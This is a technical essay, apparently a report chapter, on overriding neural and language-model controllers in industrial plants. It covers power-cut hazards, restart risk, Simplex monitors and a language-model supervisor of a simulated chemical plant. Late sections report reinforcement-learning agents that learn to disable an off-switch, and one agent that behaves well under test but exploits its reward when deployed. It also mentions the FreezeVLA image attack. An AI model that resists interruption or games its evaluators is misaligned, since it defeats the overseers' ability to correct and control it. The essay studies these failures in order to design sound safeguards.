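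Fewer spurious trips also make people less likely to bypass the device. If the vessel's heater stopped every month for no reason, the operators would soon want to disable the trip. Bypassing it for one week each year adds 168 ÷ 8,760 = 0.019 to the probability of failure on demand, more than four times the 0.0044 from hidden failures.

Repairs can also leave a plant unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a plant that switches off both of its protective devices for a month whenever either one fails. They calculate that these repairs add 0.0015 to the average probability that the protection is unavailable when needed, compared with 0.000026 from independent hidden failures. Leaving the healthy device in service during the repair almost eliminates the added probability.

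IEC requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate and to state how people will end each bypass. If a plant keeps running while technicians repair its only protective device, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the device did. An operator beside the stop button doesn't meet this standard on their own, because HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. Switching off the vessel's heater during the repair, or having a second trip device, would be safer.

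### What the formulas leave out

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure assumes the two are unrelated. IEC warns that a fault in the control equipment may both create a demand and disable similar protective equipment. If this happened on one demand in 20, the vessel would have 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 accidents a year, 11 times the calculated figure.

The formulas also cover only parts that work at first and later break at random, not a limit that was wrong from the first day. For example, if the neural controller runs the vessel half full, a trip set at 106 °C lets the water reach 113 °C even when every part works. The real probability of failure for a demand at full power is then close to 1, not 0.0044. A second device with the same trip point would not help, and the yearly test in hot oil would not reveal the mistake because it checks only whether the contactor opens.

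SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) has a separate term for failures whose probability does not depend on testing. Engineers have to estimate its value largely by judgement, but even a rough estimate is informative. If they think there is a 1% chance that the trip point is wrong, that adds about 0.01 to the probability of failure, however often the system is tested. This is more than twice the contribution from the hardware.

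A trial on the vessel itself could reduce it. Engineers could temporarily lower the trip point to 80 °C, fill the vessel with 60 kg of cool water and run the heater at full power. If their model is right, the water should peak no more than 7 °C above that, including the thermometer's error. A higher peak would show that they had underestimated the delay or the stored heat, while the water was still more than 20 °C below its limit.

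## When is cutting power itself dangerous?

The reliability calculations for the heated vessel count every opened contactor as a success. This is correct for the vessel because the water can only cool once the heater is off. But some other processes need electricity to stay safe, and an override controller that cut all their power could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

### Processes that need power

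A crane can hold its load without power if a spring clamps the brake when the current stops, but a lifting electromagnet drops its load at once. On an electricity grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second. Disconnecting a large power station because its controller looks suspicious leaves the grid short of power, and other stations may then disconnect to protect their equipment.

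Chemical batches that give off heat are a common industrial case. Suppose the vessel held a reacting mixture with the same heat capacity as the water, and the reaction released 20 kW at 80 °C. A stirrer and a cooling pump normally carry this heat away, and cutting all the power would stop both. As a rule of thumb, a reaction runs twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so at temperature T the mixture releases

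20 × 2^((T − 80)/10) kW

Each degree of warming takes 502 kJ. Dividing 502 by the heat output gives the time per degree, and adding up these times from 80 to 110 °C gives

(502/20) × (10/ln 2) × (1 − 1/8) ≈ 317 seconds

The mixture would pass 110 °C in just over five minutes, assuming no heat is lost and the ingredients aren't used up. By then it would be releasing 160 kW, more than the vessel's heater can supply. Restarting the stirrer late could make things worse, because ingredients that had settled into layers might then react all at once.

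An aluminium smelter can go longer without power. It runs a very large current through a potline, a row of pots filled with molten salt, and this current also keeps the salt molten. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records an electrical flash at a smelter that threw out molten material. A protective device cut the potline's power a minute later, and the line restarted 90 minutes after the accident. The losses came to €171,630, including damage from the flash itself.

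A longer cut is much more serious. In April 2017, after a long blackout at Aluminium Bahrain, one potline went another three hours without power while workers made a repair. The line froze, and staff had to stop 274 of its 336 working pots. Judging by these two cases, the limit is somewhere between 90 minutes and several hours, though it will vary between smelters.

Recovery can take far longer than the outage. Spain's national blackout of 28 April 2025 struck while Alcoa was restarting its San Ciprián smelter, where it had cut production in 2021. Reuters' *Alcoa sees up to $110m loss as Spain aluminium smelter restart delayed* (2025) reports that the company then expected to finish the restart by mid-2026. The possible $110 million loss isn't all physical damage, since Alcoa's *San Ciprián Smelter Resumes Restart Following National Power Outage* (2025) explains that the company and its partner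 assessed the damage, then paused the work while they sought government assurances about the grid.

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after a successful shutdown. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing heat. A few hours later, this heat is still around 1% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 30 megawatts, the same amount that 300 of the vessel's heaters produce.

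The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, modelled what would happen if the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania lost both the grid and its own generators. At first, steam from the reactor would drive a cooling pump, with batteries powering the pump's controls. Without emergency measures, the accident would develop as follows:

| Hours after the blackout | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The batteries run out |
| 5 | Coolant stops flowing |
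| 13 | The bottom of the reactor vessel dries out |
| 20 | The reactor vessel and containment fail, and radioactive material starts to escape |

In the NRC's SOARCA study, no radioactive material escapes from a nuclear plant that has lost power if operators connect another source of electricity, control the water flow by hand and start portable pumps within the first ten hours. *SOARCA Process, Step 2* describes a harsher case, in which the plant also loses its batteries and the safety systems quickly stop working. An override controller authorized to cut every circuit could create that case by itself.

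At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the automatic shutdown worked, but about 40 minutes later a tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, and fuel melted in three reactors. TEPCO's *Accident Review*, the operator's own account, reports that losing battery power disabled monitoring as well as cooling from the control room. Instruments therefore need protected power as much as pumps do.

### The risk of starting again

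Cutting power can be dangerous even when the unpowered state is safe, because restarting the plant is hazardous. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several reasons. Valves may be in the wrong position, feed tanks may be empty, and many plants need manual operation during start-up. Operators at a plant that rarely stops have little practice, and they may be tired and under pressure to resume production. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes start-up as "a particularly vulnerable time".

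Accidents are often said to be five times more likely during start-up than during normal operation. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020) repeated this figure in advice on reopening plants after the COVID-19 shutdowns. The CSB, which investigates chemical accidents in the United States, traces it to a 1995 handbook that cites a 1992 list of large property losses in the oil and chemical industries. The figure is therefore based on unusually expensive accidents from more than 30 years ago.

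It is also unclear whether the ratio compares hourly accident rates or total numbers of accidents. Suppose a plant spends one week a year starting up and the other 51 running normally. If the ratio compares hourly rates, a one-day restart adds as much risk as four extra days of normal operation. If it compares totals, the hourly rate during start-up is 5 × 51 = 255 times the normal rate, and the same restart adds as much risk as 254 extra days. A plant that tripped by mistake every month would add 48 days' worth of risk a year on the first reading and more than eight years' worth on the second.

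The CSB also quotes the handbook's publisher as finding that most incidents happen during start-up. If incidents were five times as likely per hour during start-up as at other times, plants would have to spend more than a sixth of their time starting up for this to be true, which is implausible for continuous plants.

Other counts are inconclusive. CSB (2005) reported that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 (8%) happened during the start-up of continuous equipment. This is close to the 9% expected for the plant above if the hourly ratio were five. But the CSB investigates only selected accidents, and it mentioned start-ups of batch processes separately. The three incidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170, so start-up accidents can be severe even if they are a small share of the total.

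The CSB's later digest cites a 2010 study that found half of refining incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. ExxonMobil led that study, according to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’*. There is good reason to believe restarts add risk, but none of these figures is precise enough for a reliability calculation.

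The digest's individual cases are more useful to a designer. In 2002, five weeks after shutting down a distillation column, staff at First Chemical in Mississippi believed it was safely isolated. It still held 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical, and steam leaking through manual valves heated the chemical until the column exploded. An override controller should therefore keep monitoring temperature and pressure after it shuts equipment down.

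In 2008, a runaway reaction killed two people at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia during a restart after a control system upgrade. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand, and that operators had too little training on the new controls. A plant that normally runs under a neural controller could have a similar problem after a trip, because the operators may be out of practice and the network's training data may include few start-ups. Unless engineers have tested the network specifically on start-ups, the fallback controller should return the plant to its normal state before the network takes over.

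### What to leave running

An override can take control from the AI without cutting power to the plant. On the batch reactor, a selector can pass control to the fallback controller while the stirrer, cooling pump and thermometers stay on. These should have a protected supply that neither the neural controller nor the override controller can switch off. The override controller needs a contactor only for equipment that is safe to stop, such as the feed pump.

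Each valve also needs a safe position, usually set by a spring, for when its power or compressed air fails. The reactor's cooling-water valve should open and its feed valve should close. Some valves are best left in their last position.

Cutting power can also be dangerous when it opens many valves at once. Oil and gas plants have blowdown valves that open when they lose power, releasing gas to a flare, which burns it. Engineers sometimes stagger the openings so that the flare can handle the flow. If an override controller cut power to all the valves together, every section of the plant could release its gas at once. The flare would have to be large enough for that, or the valves would need a backup supply to keep the openings staggered.

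A staged response lets the override controller try milder measures first. On the batch reactor, it might switch to the fallback controller at 84 °C, then stop the feed and apply full cooling at 90 °C. At 96 °C, a spring would open a valve and let cold water pour in from a raised tank. This last stage needs no electricity, but it ruins the batch, and it works only if water is compatible with the chemicals and the vessel has room for it. If cooling failed completely, the mixture would go from 84 to 96 °C in about two and a half minutes, so each stage would have little time to work before the next one had to start.

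### Exit states agreed in advance

The right response can also depend on what the machine is doing. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) considers industrial robots that lose their authorisation to act. A robot can lose authorisation partway through a movement, and stopping there can create a new hazard. If a robot is carrying an engine block across an aisle, freezing leaves the block hanging over the aisle. Putting it down takes several more seconds of movement, which is unauthorised unless someone has approved it beforehand.

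Gill-Lakhowal proposes an approved exit state, a condition that people have agreed the machine should move to when it loses authority. Losing authority differs from a fault or a hazard because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Some plants may already have suitable exit states in their valve positions, safety functions or industry standards such as PackML, which defines operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, which covers batch processes. Engineers should check that these exit states cover every action the AI can take.

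For the batch reactor, a list of exits might look like this:

| Stage of the batch | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Filling with the first ingredient | Close the feed valve and stop |
| Adding the second ingredient | Close the feed valve, then keep stirring and cooling |
| Reacting | Keep stirring and cooling until the reaction is over and the mixture is below 40 °C |
| Emptying | Finish emptying, so that nothing sets solid in the pipe |

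The fallback controller should carry out these exits, as with braking in a category 1 stop. The Robot Report describes an attack called FreezeVLA, in which a single manipulated image froze a robot's decision-making and made it ignore later instructions. A robot frozen this way could not put down the engine block if its AI had to plan the movement.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit. Random tests can miss short stages, however. If a dangerous moment takes up 2% of the cycle, it takes about 150 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Engineers should therefore also test every change of stage deliberately. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends documenting how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. This delay should be budgeted in the same way as the vessel's five seconds.

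### Should the power cut be unconditional?

Like the trip amplifier, an unconditional power cut needs no software, and it is easy to test because it does the same thing every time. Every exception adds a way to prevent the cut. For example, if a rule keeps the power on while a batch is reacting, and the neural controller reports the batch's stage, a false report can keep the power on indefinitely.

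Even Vention, which sells AI-based machine controllers and advertises a "post-PLC era", accepts part of this argument. It told ProFood World, in *The PLC Will Not Die*, that certified machine safety still depends on separate, hardwired devices.

Robotics researchers have argued for a more gradual response. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Robey explains that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots because engineers could anticipate most risks. AI-enabled robots handle more varied inputs, so Robey favours several layers of protection. The Robot Report similarly recommends containing the affected part of a system without stopping an entire fleet. Neither source gives failure rates for the extra layers. The case is stronger in the chemical and nuclear examples, where the power cut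 itself can cause the accident.

A rough calculation shows when a staged response is worth its extra complexity. The vessel's single trip device fails on 0.0044 of demands, which is within SIL 2. If a staged response has four steps that must all work, and each fails independently with that same probability, the sequence fails on 1 − (1 − 0.0044)⁴ = 0.0175 of demands, which is only SIL 1. Let u be the chance that cutting the power causes an accident as bad as the one it prevents. Simply cutting the power then leads to harm on roughly 0.0044 + u of demands, so it is safer than the staged response only if u is below about 0.013.

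The simple cut is clearly better for the heated vessel, where u is practically zero, but u is close to 1 for the batch reactor in mid-reaction, so even a mediocre staged response is far better there. The calculation leaves out mistakes in the staged sequence's logic, which could make the simple cut the better choice in a close case.

Like the vessel, most conveyors, electric heaters and machine tools can safely have their power cut, provided that nothing falls or keeps moving dangerously when it goes off. Grids, reactors and heat-producing batches need staged responses. A smelter can have an automatic power cut, as ARIA's case illustrates, but it needs a deadline for restoring the current before the pots freeze.

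At every plant, an override should unconditionally remove the neural controller's authority, even where cutting the power has to wait. The override controller can then use its own measurements to choose between stages, with a hardware timer that moves to the next stage if the current one takes too long. This requires a fallback controller that can run the process. If only the neural controller can keep the process stable, the plant has no safe way to override it and should not be running under AI control.

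### Reluctance to lose production

Operators and managers also judge an override by what it does to output. Joe Zembas, a senior engineering leader at Procter & Gamble, told ProFood World that he would not put an AI controller on a production line because rebooting a running line loses production, while rebooting a desktop computer only wastes a minute. The same concern gives a plant that already has an AI controller a reason to delay or bypass an override.

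Reluctance to stop a batch reactor is partly rational. Suppose that stopping it ruins $50,000 of product and an overheated batch would do $5 million of damage. Looking only at money, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of overheating exceeds 1%. If switching to the fallback controller loses only $500 in efficiency, the threshold for switching is 0.01%. Switching to the fallback first therefore lets the override controller act on much weaker evidence.

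In the last stage, the cold-water valve should open automatically rather than depend on that argument. Someone who hesitates at 96 °C to save $50,000 has less than two minutes before the mixture reaches 110 °C.

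## What has been tested with a neural network in the loop?

Much of the evidence for override controllers comes from tests without a neural network. The restart experiments and the tests of the hardware guard used conventional control programs. Governable AI's prototype did supervise a language model, but only on a grid puzzle. A smaller group of studies put a neural network in control of a machine or a simulated plant and gave something else the authority to overrule it. Some also let the network learn under that supervision, which can make it depend on being corrected or teach it to avoid correction.

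### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested their monitor on two real machines. One was a pendulum, a rod that pivots at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. A small network with 769 adjustable numbers reads two angles and their rates of change, then sets the motor's voltage. On a single chip, three processor cores run Linux and the network, and the fourth runs the monitor and the fallback controller. Only the monitor's partition can reach the sensors and the motor, so every command from the network must pass through it.

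The team trained the network in simulation, moved it to the real pendulum and gave the pendulum a strong push. The network's response moved the rod toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. The paper shows one event in detail but does not report how many pushes the team tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Even 20 pushes without a fall would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

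The timing figures are better documented. Across 10,000 measurements, the full exchange between the monitor's partition and the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, so the slowest exchange finished about 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. A slightly larger network could miss it. The monitor checks for late outputs, but the paper reports no trial in which the network was late.

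The team also checked the ellipsoid that triggers the switch by simulating the fallback controller from many points on its edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%. The controller recovered the pendulum every time, but the team acknowledges that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and to either side, and the network uses these distances to choose a speed and a turning rate. As obstacles get closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover. The team tested this in three ways:

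- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The speed limits took effect in both turns and on part of the straight, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

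The network's speed commands normally cannot exceed 1 metre per second, so only the tests at higher speeds exercised the speed limits.

The protection is weaker at the sides than at the front. The corridor is about two metres wide, so the team kept the side safety zones small to avoid stopping the rover too often. They justify this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 metre per second. But the monitor is not supposed to rely on the network, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still got through, though the paper shows only one run at the doubled speed.

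The same shortcut would be dangerous on the heated vessel. An engineer who assumed that the network never commands more than 50 kW would halve the allowances for delay and stored heat, and so set the trip at 107.5 °C. If the heater then ran at full power, the water could reach 111.5 °C.

Both experiments tested overruling, but neither tested a power cut or a restart. The hypervisor that separates the partitions can shut one down and restore it from a clean backup, but the team left this for future work. Three of the seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

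### Language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests language models as supervisors of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. The plant's reactor is unstable without control. Ordinary PI controllers (PID without the rate-of-change term) operate the valves. The language model can change the controllers' targets within limits, switch on control loops that engineers have already built, run approved procedures such as a 25% production cut, order a shutdown or do nothing. It makes a decision when an alarm sounds or every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode.

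Each supervisor was tested on the same 39 episodes, with three variations in sensor noise for each of 13 scenarios. In 15 episodes, the plant would trip under a reduced version of its normal control. In another 15, the plant would recover without help, so the right response was to do nothing. The remaining nine required a change of product grade.

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Episodes with needless interventions, out of 15 | Average production (m³) |
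|---|---|---|---|
| None, reduced control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| None, full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The language models prevented almost every trip that the reduced control would have allowed. The nine rules and the full conventional control prevented all of them, and the conventional control produced more than any language model. Both of GLM-5.2's trips happened in episodes where the reduced control alone would have avoided a trip, so the supervisor caused them.

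The models were much better than the rules at diagnosing faults. Sonnet-5 at high effort finished with the correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with three for the rules. But better diagnosis made little difference to safety. In a separate test, a simple classifier identified the fault only 52% of the time, yet fixed responses based on its guesses avoided a trip in all 16 cases. One of the ready-made responses, a set of loops that reduce production as the reactor nears its pressure limit, works against most of the faults. Much of the models' safety record is therefore due to the conventional engineering behind the available actions.

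Counting trips also hides poor operation. Alhazmi ran the scripted rules and the conventional control, but not the language models, on 64 further scenarios with three noise variations each. The rules avoided a trip in 191 of the 192 episodes and the full conventional control in 189, but the rules spent about 11 times as long outside the plant's operating constraints as the conventional control did.

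### A check that never acted

Every action had to pass two checks before it took effect. A static check enforced limits such as the largest permitted change to a target. A shadow check then ran two copies of the simulated plant six hours into the future, one with the proposed action and one without. It rejected any action that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner, or leave too little margin in pressure or temperature.

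Sonnet-5 at high effort made 468 decisions. The shadow check rejected none of them, and the static check rejected three because the changes were slightly too large. Alhazmi then repeated the 39 episodes without the shadow check, and again without either check, and there were still no trips.

This result suggests that the model's proposals were safe, but it is almost no evidence of whether the check works, because nothing went wrong without the check either. A protective device is tested when a demand requires it to act, and these episodes contained no demand that the check could have met.

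The design also made rejections unlikely. The model could test an action in simulation before proposing it, and the shadow check used the same simulator, so a model that used this tool well would already have dropped any action the check would reject. An error in the simulator would have affected both the model's test and the check. Alhazmi gave the simulator perfect knowledge of the plant's state and of the disturbance, which no real plant could supply, so that any remaining failures would come from the decisions or the checking method.

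There were failures. The three trips in the study all involved the liquid level in the stripper, a vessel that removes leftover reactants from the product:

- Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a problem with the feed's composition for a sticking valve. It switched on the right control loop too late, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours.
- GLM-5.2 took five actions against a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and the stripper ran too low after 16.5 hours.
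- GLM-5.2 diagnosed another disturbance correctly, then changed its mind and responded to a loss of feed that had not happened. The stripper overfilled after 22 hours.

The shadow check's only two rejections in the whole study came during the low-effort Sonnet-5 episode, which tripped anyway. (Elsewhere the paper states that none of the three trips involved any rejections, so its account of this episode is inconsistent.)

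The check failed because it evaluated each action separately and only over the next six hours, while the combined effect of several actions built up over 10 to 22 hours. A Simplex monitor avoids this failure by also requiring that the plant end each interval in the recoverable set. On the heated vessel, a check that tested only for a breach of 110 °C within the next six seconds could approve full power four times in a row between 105 and 109.8 °C. By then, the stored heat would carry the water past the limit.

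A convincing test would give the check known dangerous actions, as the restart experiments and the hardware guard's tests did by injecting faults and malicious commands. It would also need enough trials. The vessel's protection is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200, and showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take about 600 demands without a failure if testing were the only evidence. The demands would have to differ, because software that handles a situation correctly once will normally handle an exact repeat correctly too.

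In 40 of 60 episodes, the models intervened when the plant needed no help. Neither check could stop this, because most of these interventions were harmless and gave no grounds for rejection. Alhazmi suggests a gate that blocks the model whenever the plant is predicted to recover by itself. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a cautious version of this gate reduced the time the model ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

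### Networks that rely on being corrected

The networks in these experiments did not learn while the override controllers were supervising them. Learning under an override is riskier, because the override changes the data the network learns from. Suppose the vessel's network is rewarded for warming the water quickly, and the override controller switches to the fallback controller at 102 °C. Whenever the network requests full power at that temperature, the fallback controller takes over and the water cools. The training data then show a safe result after each request for full power, so training does not teach the network to stop making that request.

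Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, the fallback controller replaced each unsafe command, and the network learned from the replacement as if it had chosen that command itself. In the other, the network's unsafe command stayed in the training data with a large penalty, and the fallback controller then brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, they tested each network without the fallback controller from 1,000 starting positions.

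The networks trained on replacements issued an unsafe command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, because seeing only corrected commands gave them no signal that their own were wrong. Those trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without an unsafe command. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms.

Agents' reliance on the override is less predictable than this result suggests. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks, a pendulum and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, then tested them with and without the override. The table shows results for one learning algorithm and one type of override.

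| Task | Penalty for triggering the override in training | Success with override | Success without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty seemed excellent with the override on but failed about two-thirds of the time with it off. A penalty made agents less likely to rely on the override but did not always prevent it. Agents trained in the same way from different random starting points also differed in whether they came to rely on the override. An engineer therefore has to test each trained network in simulation with the override off to see whether it depends on being corrected.

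The agents that performed best overall were trained without an override but penalised for breaking the safety limits. This is only practical in a simulator, because the agents learn by breaking the limits. Where training has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using an override and penalising the agent each time the override intervenes. They also found that agents learned better when the override acted only at the last moment than when it made small corrections along the way, because they gained more varied experience.

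Some designers treat a network's reliance on the override as useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, which reduces communication. Without the override and its penalty, the average wait fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 across three simulated tasks, and the controlled systems generally strayed further from their targets. The paper describes the override as a safety floor that the network can use. In another test, with a fixed wait on the pendulum task, the override acted on 80.6% of steps, so the fallback controller was in control most of the time and the network added little.

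Relying on the trip device more often also makes accidents more likely. If the vessel's network needed the single device every day instead of once in ten years, the expected number of accidents would rise about twentyfold, to nearly 0.009 a year, the maximum set by the device's own failure rate.

### Retraining after an override

Phan and colleagues also used the time after each override to correct the network. In their Neural Simplex Architecture, the network keeps proposing commands while the fallback controller runs the plant. A simulation calculates what each command would have done, and the network receives a penalty for the unsafe ones. The network can resume control once the plant is well inside the recoverable set or a simulation predicts that no new override will be needed soon.

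One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its fallback controller brakes, so the rover is recoverable only if it can stop in time. At 0.8 metres per second with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres. The monitor adds 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors, so it takes over if the next command would bring a rover at that speed within 0.41 metres of an obstacle.

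The monitor took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those takeovers. In later tests without the monitor, from the same 1,000 starting points, the original network issued an unsafe command in 100 runs and the updated network in 8. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The extra training was effective because it concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped much less.

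The other test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls blood sugar by delivering insulin. Insulin cannot be removed once it is in the body, so the fallback controller can only stop the pump, much as the vessel's can turn off the heater but not cool the water. The team deliberately used a poorly trained network. The monitor had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

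The rover's improvement from 100 unsafe runs to 8 would mean over 90% fewer demands on the protection. However, both tests were simulations, and the rover trained and drove among the same fixed obstacles. In a real plant, the simulation used to check the network's commands could be wrong. Even after retraining, the rover had eight unsafe runs in 1,000, which is far too many to operate without an override.

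### Learning to avoid interruption

A network can also learn to prevent an override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

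Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of what comes next. Two standard rules calculate this target differently:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest value of any action in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action actually taken in the next state)

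The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best action next, even if a person is about to force a different one. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimates.

Another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples shows the effect in numbers. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 points at every step, for a total value of 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.8. It can also take a route that earns 1 point at every step, for a total value of 2. However, this route passes through a place where someone may interrupt the agent, in which case it earns nothing for that step. If this happens half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still estimates the route's value as 2 and keeps taking it. Sarsa learns the lower value and switches to the option worth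 1.8, where nobody can interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if it will not be interrupted again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so by having the update use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to groups of learning agents that people can interrupt independently.

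The proof requires the agent to keep exploring every situation, so it must sometimes ignore an interruption. In one version of the theorem, the chance that an interruption takes effect can be 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. No plant would accept a trip that the neural controller could ignore one time in a hundred, so the proof doesn't cover an override controller, which has to work unconditionally. Orseau and Armstrong warn that interrupting every time can stop the agent from finding the best strategy. This matters little on the vessel, because the network doesn't need to explore temperatures near the trip point.

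*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared four algorithms in a small grid world. A supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off-switch. Q-learning and the corrected form of Sarsa did not learn to disable the switch, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm did. Evolutionary algorithms try many versions of a controller and keep those with the highest total reward, so they keep versions that disable the switch if doing so leads to more reward.

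According to Langlois and Everitt, whether an algorithm leaves the switch alone depends on the quantity it tries to maximise, and whether forced actions count towards that quantity. An earlier explanation was that it depends on whether the algorithm is on-policy, learning about the behaviour it is following, or off-policy like Q-learning, which can learn about a different behaviour. The corrected Sarsa contradicts this explanation because it is on-policy and still left the switch alone. In another of their experiments, the evolutionary algorithm learned to behave well when a supervisor tested it in simulation and to exploit a flaw in its reward when acting for real.

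Algorithms that ignore interruptions can also ignore harmful changes to their actions. In a further test, the agent could pick up a small reward that made most of its later moves random. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa took the reward because they ignore any difference between the action they choose and the action that happens. The other two algorithms avoided it. A neural controller that ignores overrides could likewise ignore a worn regulator that delivers 80 kW when set to 100 kW.

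These proofs apply to programs that store a separate value for every state and action in a table. A neural network estimates the values instead, and one update can change its estimates for many states at once, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to neural controllers.

### Training the vessel's controller

The studies of reliance recommend a penalty for triggering the override, while the work on interruption suggests that a network should learn nothing from being overridden. Both views have merit, because a penalty can encourage unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior. If the vessel's network also controlled a stirrer, it could avoid penalties by keeping the water cool, as intended, or by slowing the stirrer so that the override controller's thermometer sits in a cool layer while the water elsewhere overheats.

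The two recommendations are compatible if the network trains in a simulator that bases the penalty on the true temperature of the hottest water, not on a thermometer reading, because the network then gains nothing by slowing the stirrer. Engineers can freeze the network before connecting it to the vessel, so that it learns nothing from real overrides. Nesti and colleagues trained their pendulum network with an evolutionary algorithm, the same type that learned to disable the off-switch in the grid world. This was harmless because the network trained in a simulator that rewarded balance and had stopped learning before the monitor began supervising it.

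A controller that updates itself every night can't avoid learning from overrides so easily, because its data include them. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes can also bias what the agent learns. On the vessel, it would remove most of the examples in which the water got too hot. Neural Simplex uses a better method, which keeps the command that the network proposed and scores it by its simulated result, whatever the fallback controller did at the time.

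### How far each design has been tested

The table includes the restart designs and the hardware guard for comparison, although neither supervised a neural network in its tests. "Proof" means a mathematical argument about all or part of the design. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex is included because some of its case studies used neural networks, which sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft. The design still prevented every collision.

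| Design | Proof | Simulation | Laboratory rig | Operating plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and network on one chip (Nesti and colleagues) | Partial, for the pendulum | Used for training and to check the ellipsoid | Pendulum and rover | No |
| Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood and colleagues) | Yes | Robots and F-16 aircraft | No | No |
| Neural Simplex (Phan and colleagues) | Relies on the Simplex guarantee | Pendulum, rover and artificial pancreas | No | No |
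| Training under an override (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | Pendulum and spacecraft docking | No | No |
| Language model with checked actions (Alhazmi) | No | Chemical plant | No | No |
| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong; Langlois and Everitt) | Yes, for learners that use tables | Grid worlds | No | No |
| Governable AI | Yes, but not for the plant's response | Grid puzzle | No | No |
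| Scheduled restarts, no neural network | Yes | Warehouse heating | Helicopter | No |
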